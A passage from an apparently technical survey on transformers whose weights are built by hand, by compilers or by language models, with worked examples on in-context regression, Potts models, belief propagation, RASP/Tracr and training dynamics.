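where each row of X is now one example. For the three points above, the slope is 12/(6 + λ), or 1.5 at λ = 2. If the noise has variance σ² and the true weights come from a Gaussian with variance τ², then λ = σ²/τ² gives the best prediction.

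Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, keep the softmax and build a transformer from four operations that each take one layer: copying between positions, multiplying matrices, dividing, and applying a linear map. Nine of these operations in sequence perform one gradient step on one example, using vectors whose length is proportional to the number of inputs, d.

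The construction for ridge regression avoids inverting a matrix from scratch by using the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse after a single example is added. With one input and λ = 2, the inverse goes from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/7 and 1/8 as the three points arrive. Multiplying 1/8 by 12, the sum of each input times its output, gives the slope of 1.5. With d inputs, the inverse has d² entries, so the transformer's vectors must have a length of about d². The theorem covers one update, and further examples require more groups of layers.

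Akyürek and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on problems with eight inputs. The predictions of one-layer networks were closest to those of a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more agreed with ordinary least squares. On noisy data, large networks behaved like ridge regression with the best λ. Vectors of length 16 were enough for ridge-like predictions, although the inverse matrix alone has 64 entries, so the trained networks seem to use a more compact method than the construction.

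Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, give a construction with an explicit error bound. It stores the current weight vector w at every position and takes one gradient step per layer. In place of softmax, attention uses ReLU(score)/N. Dividing by N inside the attention layer removes the dependence on the number of examples. Because t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), two heads can compute a signed error exactly, and a third can apply the penalty. To predict within ε, the network needs

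⌈2κ ln(BₓB_w/2ε)⌉ + 1 layers

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature that the network must handle, penalty included, and Bₓ and B_w are bounds on the inputs and weights. With curvatures between 0.1 and 1, BₓB_w = 10 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 126 layers. A penalty that adds 0.1 to every curvature reduces it to 70.

The constructions for other methods use more heads or layers. For logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label, the bound on the number of heads grows like 1/ε², because a sum of ReLUs can only approximate the gradient. For the lasso, a regression that sets many weights to zero, the number of layers grows like 1/ε.

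### Choosing an algorithm in context

The best penalty depends on the noise, which is unknown in advance. Bai and colleagues therefore construct transformers that fit several methods to one part of the examples, then choose among them by testing each on the rest.

Suppose the candidates are λ = 0 and λ = 5, and the network uses each to fit a line to the points (1, 2) and (2, 4). The slopes are 10/5 = 2 and 10/10 = 1. For the held-out point (−1, −2), the lines give predictions of −2 and −1, so the network selects λ = 0. Bai and colleagues use this mechanism to come close to the best possible prediction when the noise level varies between sequences.

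In their other mechanism, the network uses a summary statistic of the examples to determine whether the task is regression or classification before fitting anything, then applies the appropriate method.

In an experiment, one transformer trained on a mix of problems, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 or 0.5, came close to the best ridge predictor for each noise level and beat ridge regression with any single fixed penalty. Transformers trained on only one noise level did worse on the other. This shows that trained networks can adapt to the noise level, but similar accuracy doesn't show that they do so by holding out examples, as the construction does.

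### The objection from pretrained language models

All these networks were trained on regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that we can learn little from them about models trained on text, which develop the ability to learn from examples in a prompt without such training.

They tested LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, on text classification. Full-batch gradient descent gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but LLaMA's predictions changed considerably when the same eight examples were reordered. They changed more than those of models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, whose updates depend on order. Fine-tuning LLaMA on the examples also led to different output probabilities and usually lower accuracy than putting them in the prompt. On one news dataset,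 accuracy was 42% after fine-tuning on 8 examples and 69% after fine-tuning on 512.

These results are strong evidence that learning from a prompt is not equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model, but weaker evidence against the construction, which fits a small linear model inside the activations. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, but they could not search every place where such an inner model might be. Sensitivity to example order does not settle the question either. Under a causal mask, even a stack of gradient-step layers depends on order, because each example is corrected using only the examples up to that point.

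Shen and colleagues also point out that more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed W_Q and W_K would be zero at LLaMA's size, while LLaMA's actual matrices are much denser. This is the least convincing part of their objection, because the zeros come from the builder's choice of slots in the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream of a linear-attention network makes its matrices dense without changing what it computes.

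### Lining up a time series

An autoregressive model is the numerical counterpart of a Markov chain. It predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of the last q values:

xₜ = a₁xₜ₋₁ + a₂xₜ₋₂ + … + a_q xₜ₋q + noise

If the coefficients are known, a builder can store them directly. For each lag, one head fetches the past value, multiplies it by its coefficient, and adds the result to the prediction. The same network works for several series at once if each coefficient becomes a matrix. The model is then a *vector autoregression*, the standard model in macroeconomic forecasting. Chen and Wang (2026) note in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that a model with p series and L lags requires p²L coefficients, or 36 for three series and four lags.

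Estimating the coefficients in context is a regression whose examples are windows of the series itself. Before a head can compare them, each position has to contain its own value together with the preceding ones. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers and Their Roles as Time Series Foundation Models*, show that one attention layer with a head for each lag can do this. The heads find the lagged values from one-hot position vectors, although lag-based encodings would also work. For the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and q = 2, the complete windows are:

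| Position | Value to predict | Lag 1 | Lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | ? | 5 | 3 |

The first three rows are ordinary regression examples. Both coefficients are 1, so the next value is 8. Wu and colleagues then apply the layers of Bai and colleagues to the windows. Their notation wraps around to the end of the series for the earliest positions, which lack a full history, so a builder should exclude those positions from the fit.

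Gradient descent is slow on such data because neighbouring values resemble each other. In this example κ is about 131, and the bound requires nearly 1,800 layers for an error of 0.01. The matrix updates of Akyürek and colleagues would need only one group of layers for each of the three windows.

*Linear Transformers as VAR Models* (Lu and Yang, 2025) connects linear attention to vector autoregression without fitting anything. In linear attention, position i contributes vᵢ(q · kᵢ), which equals (vᵢqᵀ)kᵢ. The layer's output is therefore a sum of past keys, each multiplied by a matrix, as in a vector autoregression. But these matrices change with the data and have rank 1, while a classical vector autoregression has a fixed matrix of any rank for each lag. The identity holds for all weights, so it doesn't show that a given layer has learned the dynamics of a series. Lu and Yang use it to design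 a forecasting architecture.

### Potts models and factored attention

A Potts model describes a fixed set of sites, each of which has one of C colours. In a protein, the sites are places in the chain and the colours are the 20 amino acids. The model comes from physics and assigns every arrangement an energy. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, use the form

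H(s) = −½ Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ U(sᵢ, sⱼ),  P(s) ∝ exp(−βH(s))

where Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the coupling between sites i and j, U measures how well two colours go together, and β is the inverse temperature. In the standard Potts model, U is 1 for equal colours and 0 otherwise.

Suppose we hide one site and know all the others. Every term that doesn't involve site i cancels, which leaves

P(sᵢ = α | the rest) ∝ exp(β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ U(α, sⱼ))

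*Factored attention* computes the same kind of sum. Its attention weights Aᵢⱼ depend only on the pair of sites, and its values only on the colours. The head sums AᵢⱼV(α, sⱼ) over all sites, and a softmax over colours gives the probabilities. Rende and colleagues therefore equate V with U and A with βJ.

Attention weights have to be positive and sum to 1, while couplings don't, so this identification needs some care. The hidden site helps, because its value vector is zero. Any weight that the head doesn't need can go there. Take three sites, with couplings of 1 between sites 1 and 2 and 0.5 between the other two pairs, and let β = 1. If V is 2U, these weights work:

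| Hidden site | Weight on site 1 | Weight on site 2 | Weight on site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If site 1 is hidden, site 2 is *a* and site 3 is *b*, the head returns 2 × 0.5 = 1 for *a* and 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 for *b*. The softmax then assigns *a* a probability of 0.622, exactly as in the Potts model. Couplings of zero can only be approached in a limit, because softmax weights are never exactly zero, and negative couplings require a second head with values of the opposite sign.

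Rende and colleagues compared factored attention with ordinary attention on 3,000 sequences from a Potts model with 20 sites and 20 colours. One layer of factored attention reached the lowest possible test loss and recovered the couplings, while one layer of ordinary attention did neither. Three layers of ordinary attention came closer to the lowest loss, but no single attention map corresponded to the couplings.

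The comparison is weaker evidence about ordinary attention in general than it seems. The ordinary head received the sum of a colour vector and a position vector, both of length 20. Twenty colours and twenty positions cannot all have independent directions in 20 dimensions, so no matrix could extract one without interference from the other. With vectors of length 40, a builder could put colours and positions in separate coordinates and set an ordinary head's weights to compute factored attention exactly.

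The attention weights here are specific to each pair of sites. In the example, sites 1 and 2 have a different coupling from sites 2 and 3, although both pairs are one step apart. A head whose weights depend only on the lag can't represent that difference. Proteins require pair-specific weights because the chain folds, so sites 5 and 80 may touch while sites 6 and 81 don't. The weights need a table with an entry for every pair. This table has no entries for the additional sites in longer sequences, and it becomes wrong if an extra symbol shifts all the sites by one. If the couplings depend only on distance, a relative encoding is enough and avoids both problems.

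### Belief propagation

The factored head needs the value of every other site. If several are hidden, evidence has to pass through them, and *belief propagation* does this. It works on *Bayesian networks*, which factor a joint distribution into a table for each variable given its parents, and on other models made of local tables, or factors.

Suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no variables in a row. Each neighbouring pair has a factor of 3 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. Separate evidence gives A a probability of 0.8 and C a probability of 0.4 of being true. The message from A to B passes A's evidence through the factor:

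true: 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6,  false: 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4

Dividing by the total gives 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.45 for the message from C. Multiplying the odds from the two messages gives 0.65/0.35 × 0.45/0.55 = 1.52, so B's probability is 0.603.

B's message back to A must leave out what A contributed. A message based on C alone gives A the correct probability of 0.784. If B sent its full belief instead, the calculation would count A's evidence twice and give 0.831. On a tree, repeating these steps until messages have crossed the whole graph gives every variable its exact probability, but on a graph with loops the result is usually approximate. A hidden Markov model is also a chain, and the forward algorithm sends messages along it in one direction.

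Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, gives each node of the graph one token, which holds the node's belief, its factor table and some indices. Two heads look up two neighbours and copy their beliefs. The feed-forward layer then combines the beliefs m₀ and m₁ by adding their log-odds:

new belief = σ(logit(m₀) + logit(m₁)),  where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and σ is its inverse

One layer performs one round. Factors with more than two inputs are split into pairs, so they need more layers but no more heads. Coppola used Lean, a proof checker, to prove that the network computes this update.

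As printed, however, the update is only part of belief propagation. It has no term for the factor table, so it would combine 0.8 and 0.4 into 0.727, but the correct value for B is 0.603. If all beliefs start at 0.5, as the paper specifies, they stay there. The update also passes on full beliefs, which causes the double counting just described. A builder could avoid both problems by giving each message its own token and applying the table before combining messages.

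The lookup as printed also needs correcting, because it scores each node by multiplying two index numbers, and the product is largest for the largest index rather than the matching one. Storing each index together with its square fixes this, as it does for positions.

The test of a trained transformer is very small. Coppola generated 20,000 graphs with two variables and one factor, and trained a two-layer transformer with about 5,000 parameters on 18,000 of them. On the other 2,000, its probabilities were off by 0.00075 on average. But in graphs this small, each probability is just the sum of two table entries divided by the sum of all four, and no evidence has to pass through an intermediate variable. Coppola also accepts that, because the network used ReLU, its internal steps may differ from those in the proof. In a separate test on graphs with loops, belief propagation was accurate in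 500 trials, but that test did not use a transformer.

### From some weights to every transformer

Coppola goes further and states that every sigmoid transformer, whether its weights are trained, random or constructed, performs belief propagation on an implicit graph. The graph's nodes are the token positions, its edges the attention weights, and its factors the feed-forward weights. Coppola calls the proof "definitional", because the graph is defined so that belief propagation on it is the same computation the transformer performs.

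Coppola responds to the charge of triviality by saying that the contribution is recognising that the two computations are the same. This would be informative only if the graph had a meaning apart from the network, such as variables with a joint distribution that the beliefs are supposed to match, and the theorem doesn't provide one. Attention weights depend on the input, so the graph changes with every sequence, whereas a Bayesian network's structure is normally fixed before any evidence arrives. The theorem also applies equally to a network with random weights, so it can't explain why a trained one predicts well.

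Even the identity requires a special feed-forward layer, because an ordinary sigmoid layer applies its weights to its inputs rather than to their log-odds. With weights of 1, inputs of 0.8 and 0.4 give σ(1.2) = 0.769, whereas adding their log-odds and then applying σ gives 0.727. The constructive claim, that a transformer with suitable weights can run belief propagation on a chosen graph, is much more useful because a reader can check the output against exact probabilities.

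### Probabilistic grammars

In a probabilistic grammar, the structure of the graph is itself unknown, because the same words can have several parse trees. Each grammar rule, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", has a probability, and the *inside–outside algorithm* sums over all the possible trees. An inside probability is the probability that a category produces a given stretch of words, and an outside probability is the probability of producing the rest of the sentence around that category.

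*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) proves that this algorithm gives the best possible prediction of a hidden word when the text comes from such a grammar. For a word w at position i, the formula is

P(w | the rest) = Σ_A P(A → w) · β(A, i, i) / Σ_B β(B, i, i)

where A and B range over the word categories and β is the outside probability. If the context makes a noun three times as likely as a verb, and "run" has probability 0.01 among nouns and 0.05 among verbs, then its probability is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.02.

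The paper's construction for English uses 50 layers, 15 attention heads and vectors of length 1,275 on average. The number of layers depends on the sentence because the probabilities for longer stretches of words build on those for shorter ones.

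## Weights written by compilers and by language models

The matrices of a 50-layer parser would be tedious to fill in by hand, but a compiler can generate them from a short program. Since late 2026, language models have also written weights from a plain description of the task.

### A programming language shaped like a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a language designed so that each operation has a counterpart in a transformer. A program starts from two sequences, the symbols (tokens) and their positions (indices). Elementwise operations, such as tokens == "a", act on each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. Two other operations, *select* and *aggregate*, together make one attention head. *Select* compares keys with queries and marks the positions that each position should attend to, and *aggregate* averages a sequence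 of values over the marked positions.

The order-1 estimator for Markov chains takes two lines:

previous = aggregate(select(indices, indices − 1, ==), tokens)

after_b = aggregate(select(previous, tokens, ==), tokens == "b")

The program's first line is the network's previous-token head, and the second line is its induction head, with values of 1 at each b and 0 elsewhere. For abacaba, the program returns 2/3, as before. Each additional symbol needs its own version of the second line, but these versions share a selector, so one head can compute them all.

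RASP's selectors either include a position or exclude it, so a program cannot express graded attention, such as the tripled weights of the packed history code or the geometric decay of the hidden Markov construction.

The dependencies between a RASP program's lines determine how many layers and heads it needs. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on several tasks, and most reached at least 99% accuracy. The program for reversing a string needs two layers, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1% when the trained network had only one. For sorting, however, a one-layer network still reached 99.0%, apparently by counting how often each symbol occurred instead of comparing symbols as the program does. Like any construction, a RASP program thus gives an upper bound on the size a task needs.

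### From three lines to weights

RASP gives the layout of a network but no weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supply these with a compiler that turns RASP programs into the matrices of a standard transformer without layer normalisation. Their main example computes the share of one symbol in the sequence so far. For the symbol a, the program and its translation are:

| Program | Part of the network | Weights |
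|---|---|---|
| is_a = (tokens == "a") | Feed-forward layer | A lookup table that writes 1 into the slot is_a at every a |
| so_far = select(indices, indices, <=) | W_Q and W_K | A score of 100 for each pair in which the key's position is not later than the query's |
| share = aggregate(so_far, is_a) | W_V and output projection | Carry the slot is_a to the slot share |

The residual stream in their example has 14 slots. Twelve hold the input (the one-hot symbol, the one-hot position and a constant 1), and the other two hold the results of the first and third lines.

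Tracr also adds a start token with a score of 50. In abca, the head at position 3 gives a, b and c a score of 100 each, so each gets a third of the weight and the start token gets less than 10⁻²². Their values are 1, 0 and 0, so the share is 1/3. If a selector marks nothing, every ordinary position scores 0 and the start token gets nearly all the weight. The previous-symbol program uses this as its default at the first position, which has no previous symbol.

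The compiled network is larger than necessary. A single head could read the slot for *a* directly, but Tracr translates each line separately, so it uses two layers and leaves half of their parts empty. Tracr also stores positions as one-hot vectors, as the aab network does, so for 1,000 positions the selector needs 500,500 entries, one for each allowed pair of positions.

Longer histories are also awkward in Tracr. An induction head of order 2 adds the scores of two comparisons, which amounts to a logical AND. The original RASP allows selectors to be combined this way, but Tracr doesn't, partly because the same method fails for OR. A position that meets both conditions would outscore one that meets only one. The programmer instead has to merge the two previous symbols into one variable with S² values, which takes 2.5 billion slots for 50,000 symbols.

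### Networks with a known answer

Interpretability researchers try to work out what algorithm a trained network uses, but they usually cannot check their answer because nobody knows the algorithm. A compiled network implements a known program, so Lindner and colleagues propose using such networks as test cases. They report that Conmy and others have already used Tracr to evaluate a method that automatically searches for the parts of a transformer responsible for a task.

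Passing a test on a compiled network is weak evidence that an interpretability method works on trained models. Lindner and colleagues call these tests "a minimum bar". Tracr gives every variable its own slots in the residual stream, which makes a compiled network unusually easy to read. Rotating the residual stream would hide the slots, but the network would still run an algorithm that a person found natural to write.

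They also tried to make compiled networks more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the residual stream. They froze all other weights and trained one matrix that maps the wide stream to a narrow one, with a penalty for changing any layer's output. The share program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. Even though only one matrix was trained, the compressed version seems to store each symbol's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled version stores it as a one-hot vector.

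### Language models that write weights

A compiler needs a program in a formal language. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a general-purpose language model can write weights from an ordinary description instead. *Weight-space programming* is the paper's term for reading, editing and writing weights by reasoning about them, without gradient descent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote small game-playing networks that beat networks trained for 100 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

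In the most striking experiment, Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, objects that Qwen's main problem was getting stuck in loops on long answers, so the edit let the model use a skill it already had. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that the evidence from the eight experiments varies greatly in strength. Some experiments rest on thousands of trials, others on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

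In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) test more systematically whether language models can write transformers from scratch. They gave Claude models 13 algorithmic tasks, such as multiplication, sorting and edit distance, and four language tasks. The rules forbade training, but the models received their accuracy on 200 examples after each attempt, and they made about 39 attempts per run. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a successful edit may come from search rather than understanding, and the same could apply here.

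Search alone probably doesn't explain the results on the algorithmic tasks. All 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples, often with a textbook algorithm. The model usually got the answers right early and used its remaining attempts to shrink the network. Its smallest fully accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters. Claude Haiku 5.5 was about as accurate, but its median was 100,000 parameters.

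The network for the greatest common divisor shows how such a small size is possible. It replaces a pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)), which has the same greatest common divisor, and repeats this 1,000 times. From 12 and 18, the pairs are (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), after which nothing changes. Each step takes three ReLU units, which are enough because

|A − B| = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A),  min(A, B) = ReLU(A) − ReLU(A − B)

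The number of repetitions limits how large the inputs can be. The pair (999, 1) needs all 1,000 steps, so the network is correct for numbers up to 999 but can fail on larger ones.

The networks for language tasks had around 190,000 parameters and were less accurate. On sentiment classification (deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative), they did much better than always giving the most common answer but fell short of 100%. On paraphrase detection, they didn't beat that baseline. The best sentiment network resembles the stored n-gram model. Attention heads fetch the recent words, and each of 1,515 handwritten word patterns has its own neuron that responds to it. A second attention layer detects earlier negating words and reverses any positive evidence that follows them, so "good" counts against a sentence when it comes after "not". The last layer adds up the evidence.

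Mehta and colleagues then asked Opus 5.5 to describe each network in at most 200 words and had a new session rebuild it from the description alone. The descriptions captured nearly everything that matters about the weights, since the rebuilt algorithmic networks were all fully accurate on new examples and the rebuilt language networks lost an average of 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

### Compiling a trained language model

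In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) train a small language model under constraints that make it easy to compile, then translate it into extra layers of a larger one. The small model, G1, writes children's stories one character at a time. It was trained on 50 million characters of text and has 5.7 million nonzero weights, all integers. The larger model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, handles the conversation and passes story requests to G1.

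Each hidden neuron in G1 outputs 1 if an integer sum z reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU units reproduce this exactly:

ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)

If z is θ − 1, the result is 0, and if z is θ + 5, the result is 6 − 5 = 1. Qwen uses bfloat16, which cannot represent every integer above 256 exactly, so the constraints on G1 keep its sums within a narrow range.

G1's input is the last 16 characters and the output of eight memory tables. For contexts of 2 to 12 characters, these tables record which character came next the last time the context occurred in the story. This method is simpler than the conditional k-gram because it keeps only the latest continuation instead of the frequencies. In smaller test models, the tables reduced the prediction error from 1.379 to 1.274 bits per character. The compiled version stores them in Qwen's recurrent layers rather than in its attention.

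The resulting model has 40 compiled layers in front of Qwen's own 24. In runs of 300 characters, it produced exactly the same text as G1 running separately. A fixed table of pseudo-random numbers, added to the scores, replaces random sampling, and the model outputs only the chosen character, so the circuit reproduces G1's choices but not its probability distribution.

On 2,000 new stories, G1 needed 1.145 bits per character and ranked the correct character first 76.0% of the time. Chawla and Dhiman compare it with stories260K, an ordinary transformer with only 260,000 weights, which needed 0.894 bits. G1 therefore typically gave the correct character a probability of 45%, and stories260K gave it 54%. An earlier project, QwenPU, runs stories260K inside Qwen by compiling a whole processor into the weights, but it takes about 25,000 steps of the large model per character, whereas G1 takes one.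 The constraints on G1 make compilation efficient but predictions considerably worse, and Chawla and Dhiman didn't test which constraint is responsible.

### Constructed and learned weights compared

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) compares constructed and learned weights directly. Its benchmark, WEBench, has 210 tasks in which a language model builds, repairs, merges or analyses small networks of many kinds. The model can write programs that analyse the weights and can run a network up to 50 times, but it may not train anything. GPT-6 Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 attempts, including all 478 on constructed weights. Of its 243 failures, 241 were on learned weights.

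One kind of constructed network contained six counters, and Astra had to find how many steps pass before each output repeats, which can be more than 10¹³. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods with the Chinese remainder theorem, without running the network.

The contrast is smaller than it looks. Most of the failures involved learned weights, but in 228 of them the correct answer also depended on real data that Astra never saw, such as photographs. No task with constructed weights depended on unseen data. Astra failed 31% of the attempts on learned weights that depended on such data, but only 6% of those that didn't. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from not knowing the inputs.

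Choosing the right weights can require knowing what inputs a layer receives. Astra had to merge pairs of similar dog breeds into single classes by rewriting a classifier's last layer. It averaged the two breeds' weights, which failed because each photograph shows only one breed. If a photograph scores 10 for its own breed and 0 for the other, the merged class scores 5 and loses to an unrelated class that scores 6. Taking the larger of each pair of weights usually works, because the features entering that layer are never negative. After Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani told Astra this one fact about the features, it found the rule and passed eight of ten attempts.

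The gap can also change from one model version to the next. Astra's successor, Astra 6.2, passed 29 of 30 attempts at tasks that were especially hard for Astra, including 14 of 15 that depended on unseen photographs.

In *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), Opus 5.5 scored 0.829 out of 1 for writing networks from scratch, 0.404 for repairing existing ones and 0.207 for compressing them without data.

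In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) had language models read the source code of 20 unpublished games and write networks to play them. In a fixed recurrent convolutional network with about 57,000 parameters, the best model's weights succeeded in 56% of attempts at new levels. Weights trained on the levels that the language models had seen succeeded in at most 11%, although training had no access to the source code. Ordinary Python programs written by the four strongest models succeeded in 97% to 100%.

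Lehmann then tried to improve the written weights with PPO, but the first update removed most of their success. Random noise of the same size did the same, which suggests that the problem was the size of the change rather than its direction. When Lehmann asked for weights that could withstand noise, two of three models produced networks that tolerated about 10,000 times as much noise. But PPO's first update on these networks was also 10 to 100 times larger, and again removed most of their success.

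Sharp thresholds and large multipliers are a plausible cause, and many constructions for Markov chains rely on them. With the packed history code for k = 5, a true match scores less than 12 points above the nearest wrong history, but changing one entry of a normalised code by 0.0001 can shift the score by 33.

But not every construction is fragile. The linear-attention layer for regression has no thresholds, and averaging its constructed weights with trained ones left the loss unchanged. Lehmann's games also reward only complete success, so a slightly damaged network may get no signal to help it recover. Next-symbol prediction gives a graded error at every position, and Lehmann's experiments don't show whether a constructed transformer would survive that kind of training.

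## Whether gradient descent reaches the constructed weights

Lehmann started training from constructed weights, whereas training normally starts from random ones. A network trained from random weights may match a construction's loss (its average prediction error) without computing the same function in the same way. Proving that gradient descent must reach the construction is harder still, and theorists have so far done so only for simplified networks.

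### Learning in stages

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences from freshly drawn Markov chains. The final loss was close to the best possible, so the networks predicted about as well as the two-layer construction. The loss fell in two sudden drops with a long plateau between them. Edelman and colleagues compared the networks' predictions with three simple strategies throughout training, and found that the networks went through them in this order:

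| Strategy | Prediction after abacaba (a, b, c) | Expected loss with two symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.69 |
| Symbol frequencies | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 0.56 |
| Pair frequencies | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 0.48 |

The last column is for long sequences and uses natural logarithms. A one-layer transformer never made the second drop.

The intermediate strategy seems to delay the final one. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains whose symbol frequencies carried no information, the models spent little time on the plateau and learned pair frequencies much sooner, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

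For chains of order 2, transformers with three heads per layer went through the same stages and then learned to use the last two symbols. Transformers with one head per layer got no further than pair frequencies. Rajaraman and colleagues found that higher orders don't require more heads, contrary to what this result suggested. Their single-head transformers learned chains of order 4 with two layers and order 8 with three, the highest order they tried. They averaged the results over three runs for each order.

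Rajaraman and colleagues stress that the networks need long training. They also used standard transformers with feed-forward layers and normalisation, which the attention-only networks lacked. Either difference could explain the conflict. Their lower bound for attention-only networks doesn't explain it, because the bound doesn't rule out a single head at order 2.

### Why training stalls

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* explains the plateaus by proving that certain networks that use too short a history are near-stationary points, where the gradient is almost zero and gradient descent therefore hardly moves.

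Suppose the second-to-last symbol is equally likely to be a or b, and the next symbol is a with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A network that ignores the second-to-last symbol does best by predicting 0.5, which is 0.4 too low in the first case and 0.4 too high in the second. A small change to the weights it already uses shifts the prediction equally in both cases, so the gain in one cancels the loss in the other and the gradient for these weights is zero.

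To do better, the network needs a head that fetches the older symbol and a second layer that compares it. Let u be the strength of the head's output and w the strength with which the second layer reads it. Their effect depends on the product uw, so if both are zero, changing only one does nothing and both gradients are zero. Random noise in training or the curvature of the loss can eventually move the network away from this point, but the theorem doesn't predict how long this takes.

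With finite weights and sequences, the gradient is small rather than zero. The paper bounds it by two terms of order

√c · E and T√c · e^(−c)

where c is the logit scale, T the sequence length and E the expected squared error of the estimated frequencies. It says that E falls exponentially with T, but the squared error of a frequency normally falls only in proportion to 1/T. The conclusion survives this correction. If c is 2 ln T, both terms still shrink roughly like 1/T.

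In an experiment with trigram data, both heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly during the first plateau in the loss. During the next plateau, both attended to the previous symbol. The loss fell again when one head shifted its attention to the symbol two positions back. The sequences had only 32 symbols from an alphabet of five, so each of the 25 possible two-symbol histories occurred about once per sequence. The plateaus therefore appear even when sequences are much shorter than the theorem requires.

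### What the convergence proofs assume

Edelman and colleagues analyse a minimal model with no softmax, only one weight for each lag and a matrix W that compares symbols. If only lag 1 has weight and W is the identity, the model counts pairs and returns (0, 2, 1) for abacaba. If only lag 0 has weight and every entry of W is 1, it counts symbols and returns (4, 2, 1).

The analysis covers the first two gradient steps for two-symbol chains, starting with equal weights everywhere. In the first step, the diagonal of W grows about four times as much as the other entries, so matching symbols begin to count more. This step does almost nothing useful to the lag weights. For a sequence of 100 symbols, the leading part of their update is proportional to 5,050 at lag 0 and 4,950 at lag 1. Lag 1 overtakes the others only in the second step, once W favours matches.

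The second layer therefore has to begin comparing symbols before the first layer gets a clear signal about which positions to attend to. Edelman and colleagues also prove that two gradient descent steps can reach the pair-counting solution, but the second step has to use specially chosen hard examples.

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* proves convergence for a longer training run and keeps the softmax. It fixes most of the weights at their constructed values and trains two matrices. One contains a first-layer score for each pair of positions, and the other compares symbols in the second layer. The position scores start at zero, while the comparison matrix starts as a small multiple of the identity, so the second layer already favours matches. Training adjusts the position scores first and then the comparison matrix.

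During the first stage, the gradient raises the score of an earlier position according to how strongly its symbol and the current one depend on each other. In a Markov chain, older symbols influence the current one only through the previous one, so they can't carry more information about it than the previous one does. The previous position's score therefore increases the most.

With two symbols, this push has a simple form. If the chain leaves a with probability p and b with probability q, the push at lag s is the average of (1 − p − q)^(s+1) over all chains. For p and q drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the averages are:

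| Lag | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.036 |

At even lags the exponent is odd, so positive and negative values of 1 − p − q cancel. This explains a pattern that Edelman and colleagues saw in both their minimal model and actual transformers. For part of training, the first layer favoured odd lags (1, 3, 5 and so on), although only lag 1 is useful for these chains.

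At the end of training, the first layer puts all but about 1/T of its weight on the previous position. The loss exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times

log T / T^(cγ)

where γ depends on how far the transition probabilities stay from zero, and c is an unspecified constant. The guarantee may be weak for realistic lengths. At a million symbols, this ratio is 0.014 if cγ is 0.5, but 3.5 if cγ is 0.1.

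Ekbote and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a reduced version of their two-layer network with the packed history code, again for order 1:

| Part of the network | Treatment in the proof |
|---|---|
| Lag scores in layer 1 | Trained in stage one |
| Scale of the attention scores in layer 2 | Trained in stage two |
| Query, key and value matrices of layer 1 | Fixed so that attention depends only on the lag and the values are one-hot symbols |
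| Feed-forward part | Assumed to return the correct code for the query, even if layer 1 attends to the wrong positions |
| Query, key and value matrices of layer 2 | Fixed, apart from the scale |
| Layer normalisation in the feed-forward part | Omitted in stage one, restored in stage two |

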